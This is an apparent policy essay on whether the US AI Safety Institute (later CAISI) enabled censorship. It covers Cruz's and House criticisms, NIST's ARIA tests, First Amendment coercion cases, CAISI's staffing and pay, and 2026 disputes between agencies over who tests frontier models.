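Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland on November 21, 2024, mainly about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with UK AISI. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted, Cruz argued that the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in America for foreign interests to disclose it.

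His remarks on censorship were mostly about President Biden's executive order, the European Union and NIST. He wrote that the order set out a plan to "determine what content Americans can see and share". He also objected to a NIST guide that listed misinformation and hate speech among the risks of generative AI. In his view, academics who define safety this way want standards that would let officials censor AI-generated material.

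Cruz's claims about US AISI were much narrower. He wrote that it had agreed with UK AISI to align their methods of evaluating models, and that the administration had not given Congress the agreement. He also wrote that the Centre belonged to the institute's consortium of outside organizations and seemed to have helped shape its draft guidance on misuse. The guidance cited the Centre several times, and Cruz expected it to act as a regulatory framework. He described no test or message in which the institute had asked a company to suppress speech.

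Cruz had a reasonable complaint about the agreement with Britain, since Congress should be able to read what an agency signs with a foreign government. But he was wrong to call UK AISI Britain's "AI regulator". The Senate Commerce Committee's press release about his letter, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, also went beyond the evidence by accusing the administration of having "already imposed" restrictions that enabled censorship, since the NIST guide was voluntary.

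The Centre told a reporter that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. Cruz thought the Centre focused on "left-wing social policy" because it mentioned unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Critics of effective altruism point instead to its longtermist origins. The Centre seems unlikely to have pulled US AISI strongly in both directions.

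### The House report and the search for documents

The House report came from a Judiciary subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. Representative Harriet Hageman, who served on the subcommittee, was still quoting the report in July 2026, in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* (Hageman, 2026). By her account, the staff wrote that the Biden administration had pressed companies to "advance equity" and reduce biased outputs, and that AI companies "raced to comply" and even let the government inspect new models before release.

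The remark about inspection presumably refers to the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies did grant early access. But the two evaluations the institute published under Biden, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, did not measure equity or political bias. The staff made the White House's pressure over bias and the institute's tests look like one program by presenting them side by side.

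The subcommittee had more detailed evidence about the National Science Foundation (NSF), a separate agency that funds university research. The subcommittee's February 2024 report criticized NSF grants for tools to detect misinformation online. In October 2023, Cruz's staff had reported that the NSF made more than 100 grants, worth over $66 million, for misinformation research between 2021 and 2023. A critic can object to these grants without involving US AISI, which did not exist for most of that period.

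There was also a serious free-speech argument behind the report. Greg Lukianoff, the head of the free-speech group FIRE, warned the subcommittee that regulating AI could restrict expression and the creation of knowledge (*Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on ‘chilling threat’ to free speech*, 2024). After the same hearing, the R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government* observed that members of both parties worry about White House officials pressuring technology companies over speech. But Lukianoff testified in February 2024, six months before the institute signed an agreement with any developer, so he could not have been describing its tests.

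In March 2025, the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 companies for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company among them. Jordan was right to seek this evidence, but he asked for it three months after his staff had concluded that the companies complied.

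Sixteen months later, Hageman cited nothing from those companies' files. Committees don't publish everything they receive, so the files may still have contained something of interest. But if Jordan had found a message in which the institute asked a company to suppress political opinions, he would have had strong reason to publish it.

By then, the Trump administration had extended the early-access practice that the House staff had found suspicious. It had signed agreements with three more developers, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing". If officials had thought that early access had been a tool of censorship, they could have ended it.

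Hageman's proposed remedy, the Preventing AI Censorship Act, would let people sue federal officials who use AI to violate their speech rights, regardless of who is president.

### The comparison with CISA

Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee made its longest argument in *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a paper mainly about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Congress created CISA in 2018 to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA also began passing reports of alleged election misinformation to social media companies, a practice known as "switchboarding". The committee thought AI agencies could similarly drift from security into policing speech.

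This is a useful warning, because CISA too began with bipartisan support and a mission that sounded technical. But how far CISA censored anyone is disputed. In replies that the committee printed at the end of its paper, Meta wrote that its moderation decisions "are our own", and Google said that it reviewed flagged content without regard to who had flagged it. Both companies had reasons to deny following orders. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said separately in 2024 that the Biden administration had pressured his company over COVID posts.

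CISA had forwarded specific posts to companies that could remove them. The committee cited no comparable action by US AISI and relied on two other claims.

One claim was that NIST wrote its guide to generative AI risks under "guidance from its AI Safety Institute". The claim's footnote cites only the press release that announced the institute. A timeline in slides from NIST (2024) shows that the agency set up a public working group on generative AI in June 2023, five months before the institute existed.

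The committee also wrote that the institute had "stood up" a testing program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to look for offensive content and "speech harms". According to the committee, the administration then "required" companies that had signed voluntary pledges to undergo ARIA's tests. This account comes closer than anything else in these documents to describing the full mechanism, which combines a definition of harm, a government test and pressure on developers to take it.

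### What ARIA tested

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not the institute, led ARIA, although NIST said the results would support the institute's testing. So the committee was wrong about who had set up the program but right that it was connected to the institute.

The claim about compulsion is weaker. The committee's footnote cites the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, among other documents. When NIST announced those agreements, it said the evaluations would build on the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, but it did not mention ARIA. ARIA's lead told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, that it was a research program "not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes".

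Five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to NIST. Testers used the applications in three situations (NIST, 2025). They asked about the television series *Friends* without wanting spoilers, planned meals around allergies and budgets, and planned trips, such as one from Gaithersburg to Baltimore by public transport. Some testers asked ordinary questions, while others tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by giving driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

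An application could break the rules by releasing forbidden information or by withholding information the user was allowed to have. An application that refused every question would therefore have scored badly. A developer who wanted a good score had no reason to suppress more than the scenario required.

The committee could still object to where the program was heading. NIST chose meal planning as a stand-in for risks such as "harmful bias", and travel advice as a stand-in for confidently stated falsehoods. It could later have applied the same methods to questions about race or elections. However, a fair account of ARIA would have mentioned that its first tests were about television spoilers, meal planning and travel advice. The committee had cited a draft of the pilot plan, and NIST (2024) had set out the spoiler test in the August 2024 version.

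The committee claimed only that the Biden administration "had begun to establish" a system of censorship, and that "it may have been only a matter of time" before the government used AI programs to censor. It recommended that Congress, before considering any new federal AI regulation, stop CAISI from curtailing speech in the name of addressing harms.

### NIST's guidance and the institute's own work

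The document that best supports the critics is NIST's generative AI profile, the guide that Cruz quoted in 2024. It covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions that developers can take, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. The risks include misinformation, disinformation and hate speech. American law protects most hate speech and many false statements. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors. A company that followed the whole guide would therefore probably have filtered some lawful speech.

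NIST's guidance was voluntary. Organizations could choose the actions that best fitted "their goals and priorities", and there was no penalty for ignoring all of them. But even voluntary federal guidance carries some weight, because a company's lawyers may prefer to follow it in case something goes wrong. A critic can reasonably think that NIST should not have told companies how to manage misinformation at all. That objection is to NIST and the executive order it was carrying out, so abolishing the institute would not have resolved it.

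The institute's draft guidance, released the same day in July 2024, gave four examples of misuse: biological weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without the subject's consent. The last two concern content, but neither is a matter of political opinion. Cruz himself sponsored the 2025 law that made it a federal crime to publish such intimate images, including ones made with AI.

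The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) does refer to bias. Cruz's committee pointed out that its definition of "red-teaming", or testing a system by attacking it, included a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Traditionally the term meant looking for weaknesses that a hacker could exploit, so the committee was right that the meaning had broadened. But the institute had taken this wording from Biden's order. The guidance was also voluntary and still a draft, and NIST was taking comments on it until March 15, 2025, almost two months after President Trump repealed the order.

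NIST's work on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI) is closer to the institute's original mission, which included standards for authenticating such content. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order* included a draft report on the subject in April 2024, and the final version followed that November. The report covers techniques such as watermarks, which are signals hidden in a file, and records of where a file came from and who has changed it.

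These techniques help people find out how an image was made, but they don't remove it. A platform could use the same information to hide AI-generated satire, and a law requiring everyone to label AI content would raise First Amendment questions. NIST's report only surveyed the available methods and required nobody to use them.

Of the institute's evaluations, the safeguard tests are the most likely to encourage censorship, because they treat refusal of a harmful request as success. If the testers had counted a lawful political question as harmful, a developer might have trained its model to refuse it. The published findings on Claude contain no sign that the testers did this.

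### What courts count as coercion

Officials may criticize what a company publishes and try to persuade it to stop, but they may not threaten it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it, and had offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if they did. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. It held that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that a reasonable person could understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

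To decide whether an official coerced a company, courts look at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. The institute's lack of regulatory power helps its defense but is not conclusive. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that also had no power to ban books. The commission sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done.

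A critic could use that case to argue that testing in 2024 was less voluntary than it looked. Biden's order required some developers to report to the Commerce Department, which also housed the institute. A company might have been reluctant to refuse a test by one part of the department while reporting to another. But to show censorship, the critic would also need a threat aimed at the model's output, and neither the announced terms of the agreements nor the published evaluations contain one.

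It is also hard to prove that the government caused a company's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which concerned CISA among other agencies, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. The Court found that they had not adequately connected the limits on their posts to the officials' requests, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content. It did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

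AI companies have such reasons too. In February 2024, Google's image generator drew Black and Asian people as America's founders and as German soldiers in the Second World War, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people. Many conservatives regard this as the clearest case of political bias built into an AI product. The institute had no agreement with any developer at the time. Google had signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, which included research on avoiding bias, so the White House is a more plausible place to look for government influence than the institute.

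This legal test assumes that a chatbot's answers are speech, which a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at an early stage of a 2025 case. It also doesn't cover quiet influence. A developer might change a model to please a government tester who never made a threat, and no court would object. Cruz's committee sensibly wanted more transparency about what agencies say to companies on speech, and a way for platforms to report pressure. Both ideas would suit AI testing, and the institute's defenders should welcome them if they are confident about its record.

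### Measuring DeepSeek's politics

The center first published a test of political content under Trump. Lutnick had told it to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, and in September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with.

To get this result, government staff needed a set of political claims, a judgment about which were false or misleading, and a way to tell whether an answer repeated them. That is much closer to a misinformation test than anything US AISI published under Biden. If the Biden administration had scored American chatbots on how often they repeated misleading claims about elections, Cruz would surely have called it censorship.

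There are good reasons to treat DeepSeek differently. Chinese law restricts what its chatbots may say, so the center was partly measuring the effects of another government's censorship. Federal agencies and American companies that might use the model have a practical reason to want to know about those effects. The comparison was also more informative than a score for DeepSeek alone, though readers cannot tell from a ratio of four to one how often either group of models repeated the narratives.

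Publishing the result was not coercion. DeepSeek may have lost customers because of it, but the government is allowed to express an opinion about a product, and the center did not threaten DeepSeek with a penalty if its answers stayed the same. Banning the model because of its politics would be much harder to defend. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Court based its decision on the recipients' rights.

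The same standard has to apply to tests of American models. If it is acceptable to measure DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan, US AISI could also lawfully have measured whether an American model treated job applicants of different races equally, published the result and taken no further action. People may still object that either test is a poor use of a small agency's time, or that its staff can't judge political claims fairly. Those objections concern the quality of the measurement, and the center could answer many of them by publishing its questions and scoring rules.

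### The order on "woke AI"

Trump went further on July 23, 2025, when he signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Trump singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a doctrine that distorts AI.

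Unlike NIST's guidance, the order carries a financial penalty. Agencies have to write its principles into their contracts, and a vendor that loses a contract for breaking them can be charged the cost of removing its model. Cruz's committee had cited Biden's guidance on federal purchasing in its footnotes, presumably because voluntary standards can become binding once the government makes them a condition of a sale. Trump's order openly sets such a condition. NIST's request in March 2025 that the institute's research partners work on "ideological bias" was mild by comparison.

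Trump's order is still not censorship in the ordinary sense. The government has wide freedom to decide what it buys, and an agency may reasonably want a chatbot that doesn't lecture its staff. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market, and it lets vendors comply partly by disclosing their instructions to the model. Courts would be more suspicious if an agency used its contracts to control what a company told its other customers.

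That line is hard to maintain with AI, because developers usually train one model and sell it to everyone. A company that retrains its model to win a federal contract may change the answers the public gets too. Under the order, the government defines the unwanted output and makes contracts depend on avoiding it, which fits the mechanism Cruz feared better than anything in US AISI's record does. Trump told the White House budget office to write the detailed guidance, and the order gave CAISI no role.

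## The removal of Collin Burns in 2026 and the shortage of qualified staff

In April 2026 the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then removed him after four days. The Commerce Department said only that it had changed its mind. Anonymous sources in The Washington Post cited his connection with Anthropic, which was in open conflict with the administration at the time.

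Burns had co-written MMLU and MATH, two sets of exam-style questions that developers used for years to compare models, and at OpenAI he led a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of both question sets, later helped found the Center for AI Safety, one of the nonprofits from which Britain's taskforce recruited. People who can test frontier models and people who fear them often belong to the same small community, so an institute that hired only for skill might still look captured by effective altruists.

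### Two accounts of the removal

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, reported the department's account that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when it selected Chris Fall instead. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to a note under the article, an earlier version said Burns would leave CAISI, which implied he had already joined.

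The AP story on ABC News says the administration hired Burns as director and fired him within days, while Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him. The accounts differ over whether Burns had started and who made the decision. Each may be roughly right, since a new federal employee can show up for work before finishing the paperwork, and a department can carry out a White House decision.

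The timing supports the Post's sources. Earlier in the year, talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic had broken down over the military's use of the company's AI in classified settings. The government then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On March 1, White House adviser David Sacks complained on X that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as they left government (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Burns's move from Anthropic to the government seven weeks later was unlikely to please Sacks.

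Still, nobody has confirmed the motive on the record. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight* stated as fact that the administration pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic, which anonymous sources can't establish. The Commerce Department must also have known where Burns had worked when it picked him, so his work history alone doesn't explain his removal four days later. Officials haven't explained the removal, but the people who objected to Burns were probably not the people who had chosen him.

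The reported objection was to Burns's former employer, not his beliefs about AI risk. His selection is more relevant to the charge of ideological capture than his removal is. Officials who had no sympathy for doomers chose a technical director from the same circle as Paul Christiano, which is modest evidence that people with the skills for the job are concentrated in that circle.

### Chris Fall and the vacancy

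Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, lists two earlier posts, as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research and as a White House official responsible for defense programs. None of these jobs was mainly about testing AI models. The department could therefore fill the top job with an experienced science administrator from outside the field, but it could hardly hire the staff who run the tests that way.

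Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary", but in April the department's statement to Mitchell had called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. The official also said that Arvind Raman, NIST's new director, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, which suggests that the resignation did not surprise the department. In October Fall became a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS (2026)).

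Raman became acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent one "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later it still hadn't.

The long vacancy suggests a shortage of qualified candidates, which the administration probably made worse. Anyone at a leading AI company who considered the job would have known about Burns's removal.

### Pay and hiring rules

The advertised salaries below are for technical jobs at the two institutes and at Anthropic. The dollar equivalents of the British salaries use the same exchange rate as the earlier budget comparison.

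| Job | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|
| CAISI research scientist, December 2025 | $120,579 to $195,200 |
| CAISI agent security researcher, February 2026 | $121,785 to $197,200 |
| UK AISI technical staff, 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $193,000) |
| Anthropic AI researcher | $315,000 to $340,000 |
| Anthropic cyber researcher, Frontier Red Team | $320,000 to $485,000 |

The American government figures come from NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* and NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026). The last job in the table is the closest company equivalent to an institute tester. According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, the team studies what AI systems can do and builds defenses. CAISI's highest advertised salary is less than two-thirds of the lowest salary Anthropic offers for that job, and Anthropic also gives full-time employees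 equity. CAISI could not come close to matching this offer, since paying 30 people $400,000 each would cost $12 million a year, more than Congress appropriated for the whole center.

Britain reaches its higher figures by adding a "technical allowance" to a civil service salary. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* lists a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the top level, so the allowance nearly doubles the pay. The government also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary, excluding the allowance.

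Britain can also recruit from more countries than CAISI, which hires only American citizens. According to UK AISI's *Careers*, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but some jobs need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level requires ten.

Both governments have loosened their hiring rules. Britain's institute can fill some types of job without open competition, while NIST has used "direct-hire authority" for CAISI's agent security team, citing a "severe shortage of candidates". Under this power, NIST doesn't rate and rank applicants or give preference to veterans, and it can extend the appointments for up to four years without another competition. It may also require a one-year trial, after which someone who took a pay cut to join would lose the job unless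 the agency certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest.

The phrase "severe shortage" is weak evidence of a shortage of people who can test frontier models, because it is one of the legal grounds for using direct-hire authority and NIST applied it to whole occupations. The job's minimum requirements are also fairly broad: a year of sufficiently senior experience in building software that trains, deploys or evaluates AI, in certain kinds of machine-learning research, or in cybersecurity. Many thousands of Americans presumably qualify. Far fewer could lead a test of an unreleased frontier model, and fewer still would accept a salary of $197,200 to do it.

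Neither institute seems to publish a breakdown of where its staff came from. The NIST careers page for CAISI, as the American center is now called, mentions software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biosecurity experts and "experienced measurement scientists". CAISI has about 30 staff, so it can't have many of each. The British institute has roughly 100 technical staff, and its senior people have included Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. But its interim director in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer.

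### Why testers tend to share a worry

Tests like the ones the institutes ran on Claude take practical skill. Until recently, people could learn it mainly at the few companies that had frontier models, at nonprofits such as METR that had access through those companies, or in a handful of university groups.

Concern about catastrophe was common in the nonprofits, academia and the companies. People founded the nonprofits because they were worried, and many of the academics chose the subject for the same reason when it offered little money or prestige. The companies select for some interest in the problem. Anthropic wants applicants for the research job to "have some familiarity with technical AI safety research" and to "care about the impacts of AI", and it lists similar knowledge among the qualifications for its red team. NIST has no such requirement for the agent security job, and asks instead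 for commitment to the Constitution and to government efficiency. But if NIST hires people from Anthropic, it will still get staff who were chosen partly for their knowledge of AI safety and concern about AI's effects.

Low government pay then narrows the group further, because it deters people who think the risk is exaggerated.

A hypothetical example shows why counting worried staff reveals little about how they were chosen. Suppose that 70% of the people who can do the job worry about an AI catastrophe, and that an institute picks 30 of them at random. On average, 21 of the 30 will be worried, and the chance that the worried are a minority is less than 1%. An outsider who sees 21 out of 30 might suspect an ideological test even though the choice was random. A figure of 27 or more would be better grounds for suspicion, because random choice would produce it only about 1% of the time. But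 this calculation requires knowing what share of the qualified pool is worried, which nobody appears to have measured.

The shortage of qualified staff does not fully answer the critics, though, because someone had to fund the training of those who qualify. According to Fortune, the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of groups that favor strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Many of those groups do advocacy rather than testing, but some of the same donors funded the nonprofits where testers were trained. On this view, a donor can shape a government institute years in advance by deciding who will have the right experience when it starts hiring.

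I find this form of the argument more persuasive, but it supports training more people rather than the usual remedy of firing those who already have the skills. If the pool of qualified staff is narrow because only worried donors would pay to train people, other donors, companies and governments can widen it by training more. Firing skilled staff would shrink the pool without widening it.

### How to tell scarcity from capture

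The most direct evidence of capture would be a pattern of institutes hiring people with ties to the safety movement over equally skilled applicants without them. An auditor could remove names and former employers from the applicants' work samples and ask outside experts to score them again. If applicants without such ties were hired much less often than those with ties and the same scores, a shortage of qualified staff could not explain the difference.

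This check would be easier in Britain. UK AISI gives technical applicants one or two skills assessments, such as a coding task, followed by two to four interviews, one of them with the institute's leaders. Its records should show who did well on the assessments and then failed at interview. The institute also says it wants "mission-first owners". That may be ordinary recruiting language, or it may favor people who already share the institute's worries, and the assessment scores would help to settle which. The comparison is harder in America because NIST doesn't rank applicants under direct hiring.

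Many people with no connection to effective altruism have learned hacking at security firms, in the armed forces or at intelligence agencies. An institute that hired its hacking team mostly from AI safety nonprofits could not plausibly say that nobody else had the skills. That claim would be more plausible for research on whether humans could lose control of AI, because few people outside the safety movement have done much of it.

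Outside testers could also check an institute's results by rerunning its tests with the same model, prompts and tools. Some disagreement would be normal, since models don't give the same answer every time and developers update them. Errors that nearly always exaggerated the danger would be much more suspicious than errors in both directions.

Companies already check individual flaws that institutes report. OpenAI fixed the two that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and whether an attack works doesn't depend on the attacker's beliefs about extinction. But nobody seems to have published an independent replication of a whole institute evaluation, and outsiders have less to work with now that CAISI's model assessments are secret. Senator Ted Budd praised the center's "informed experts" in a June 2026 letter from his office, but his praise can't replace a replication of their tests.

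Replication would not catch bias in the choice of what to test, so somebody other than the testers should have a say in that.

### Remedies, and the cost of a ban

Some of the worry about Burns may have been about an ordinary conflict of interest, which governments have standard ways to handle. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, and NIST requires new CAISI staff on the agent security team to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days and every year thereafter. An employee with shares in an AI company can sell them. Confidential filing protects the employee's privacy, but the public has to trust NIST to spot conflicts.

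Recusal works well for a tester who can be moved to another company's model, but less well for a director. In June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, Fall held technical meetings with the company, according to Transformer. Burns would presumably have had to stay out of them, leaving the center without its director in one of its most important cases of the year. This would have been a respectable reason to move him to a different job at CAISI, but the department didn't cite it.

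Neither remedy addresses shared beliefs among the staff. Secondments might, depending on who lends the people. The secondment law that brought Ben Buchanan to the Biden White House does not cover AI companies. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that Congress passed it "to bring technical academics into government to work on pressing issues", and it does help with the shortage of experts. But many of the available experts work at organizations funded by the donors critics distrust. Borrowing people from the military and intelligence agencies would do more to vary the staff, as Britain's choice of an interim director from GCHQ suggests. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, CAISI has also offered guest researcher arrangements, which could bring in skeptical academics without requiring them to give up their jobs.

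Mixed teams of skeptics and safety researchers would probably help more than any rule about who may apply, especially if the two sides agreed before a test on what score would be worrying. Better pay would also help, and critics who object that the staff are too alike have good reason to support it, since it would attract people who don't see the work as a calling.

A ban on former employees of the leading companies would harm the institutes much more. Even if it covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have excluded Christiano and Burns in America, and Leung and Irving in Britain. The institutes would lose people who know from working at a company how it builds its safeguards and where it has probably cut corners. They would also have to recruit more from the nonprofits and university groups, where worry about catastrophe is at least as common and which rely more on effective altruist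 money.

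## The 2026 contest between agencies and the charge of duplication

Few people can test frontier models, so a government that has two offices run the same tests wastes some of their time. Critics of the institutes say this already happens. Some argue that the regulators of medicines, cars, finance and consumer products govern AI wherever people use it, which leaves little for a separate body to do. Others point out that security agencies, AI companies and private evaluators also test models. In June 2026 the Trump administration added to the overlap when it put the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and spies on foreign communications, at the center of a new program for testing models' hacking abilities.

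### The case for existing regulators

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the duplication argument about regulators in Technology Liberation Front's *Is AI Really an Unregulated Wild West* (2023). He listed laws and agencies that already applied to AI, and noted that courts were starting to settle new problems case by case. He also suspected that some agencies were regulating algorithms too heavily, and singled out the Federal Aviation Administration. R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* quotes his remark that America had no "Federal Internet Agency or National Software Bureau" for the digital revolution and does not need a Department of AI now.

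Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, worried more about competition and told a House Judiciary subcommittee that overregulation was the biggest threat to a vibrant AI market (Chilson, 2025). The Council on Foreign Relations published a more legal version of the argument, that most areas where people could use AI already have at least one regulator and many of these regulators may not need new powers.

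Having each industry's existing regulator oversee AI works well for products with a known purpose. If a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask how many tumors it misses, in which patients, and whether a doctor checks the results. A single AI regulator would have to learn as much about every industry, and would probably be too strict with some products and too lenient with others.

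But Thierer was arguing against creating a new regulator, and neither institute is a regulator. In congressional testimony in 2025, he also recommended giving agencies the resources and training to handle new AI issues, especially in cybersecurity (R Street Institute). A small technical office that other agencies can consult is one way to do that.

Some free-market writers cite CAISI as a reason not to regulate. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argued that the government didn't need coercive power over AI companies because CAISI already evaluated models by agreement. It endorsed a suggestion from policy analysts Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share models with materially new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner called the center an "early alert system" that gives some independent support to companies'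 safety claims.

### Can a regulator test a model that has no use yet?

The FDA's authority over medical software depends on what the maker intends the software to do. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't intend it for diagnosis or any other single job. The FDA could still test an unreleased model on a thousand medical questions, but the score would be a poor guide to products later built on it. A company building such a product might add its own instructions, connect the model to patient records and have a doctor review the answers.

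Hacking and weapons are even harder for a sectoral regulator to address, because the dangerous user may not belong to any regulated industry. Bank supervisors can tell a bank how to use a model, but they have no authority over a criminal who uses the same model to attack the bank.

Regulators could help decide what to test. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Financial regulators know which systems an attacker would target, which helps anyone writing a test. But to run the test before release, each regulator would need early access to the model, secure computers and specialist staff. A dozen regulators doing this for every new model would duplicate far more work than one institute does.

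Some flaws are also more efficient to fix before a model reaches any industry. The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent could have exposed a user's account at a bank, a pharmacy or a shop. OpenAI fixed them once, so the regulators of those three industries didn't each have to discover them.

### Private evaluators as substitutes

Private testing is a more serious challenge to the institutes because it often covers the same abilities. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it measured hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. Private groups routinely compare models on most of these, so the US government could probably have got much of the same information elsewhere.

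Chemistry is a better example of how the two can work together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the private company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, as the American center was by then called. DualChem asks realistic questions with ambiguous purposes, such as how to carry out a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas many earlier tests asked models for something plainly harmful.

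Scale tested about 30 frontier models on these questions. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but didn't find that pattern.

Scale supplied most of the expertise to build the test, while the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks. Max Fenkell, who handles Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field, but that the government had to analyze the findings and make policy. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. The partners announced their collaboration in February 2025, so this first test took about 20 months.

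A government that relied entirely on companies like Scale would have trouble judging their independence. Meta, which develops its own advanced models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Private evaluators also need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and they usually can't see classified information about weapons. CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington national security think tank, warned that AI expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was "playing catch-up". Without its own testers, a government would also struggle to tell good private evaluations from bad ones.

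Several proposals would use private evaluators under government supervision. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would let accredited private verifiers add to the government's examinations, but only the government could impose binding consequences. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license auditors to regularly assess how well developers reduce risks. These audits would cover a company's practices as well as its models' capabilities, so they wouldn't simply repeat CAISI's tests.

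### The dispute over who should lead

In May 2026, days after CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, its staff had to remove the announcement from NIST's website without being told why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The Washington Post's sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House.

The White House was deciding at the time who should test AI models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had proposed a new evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce Department officials resisted. One person called the argument a "knife fight" (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*).

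The intelligence agencies had a good claim to part of the work. The NSA employs some of the government's best hackers and announced its own AI security center in September 2023, a few weeks before the Commerce Department announced US AISI. The NSA was already testing Mythos in May, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access, but he also thought that Commerce should have a role.

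Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, came to a similar view. He thought Cairncross's proposal made a lot of sense for cybersecurity, but that no agency had all the expertise needed to review a general-purpose model. The NSA, for example, doesn't specialize in biological or chemical weapons. He wanted the intelligence agencies to take part in the assessments without being in charge of them.

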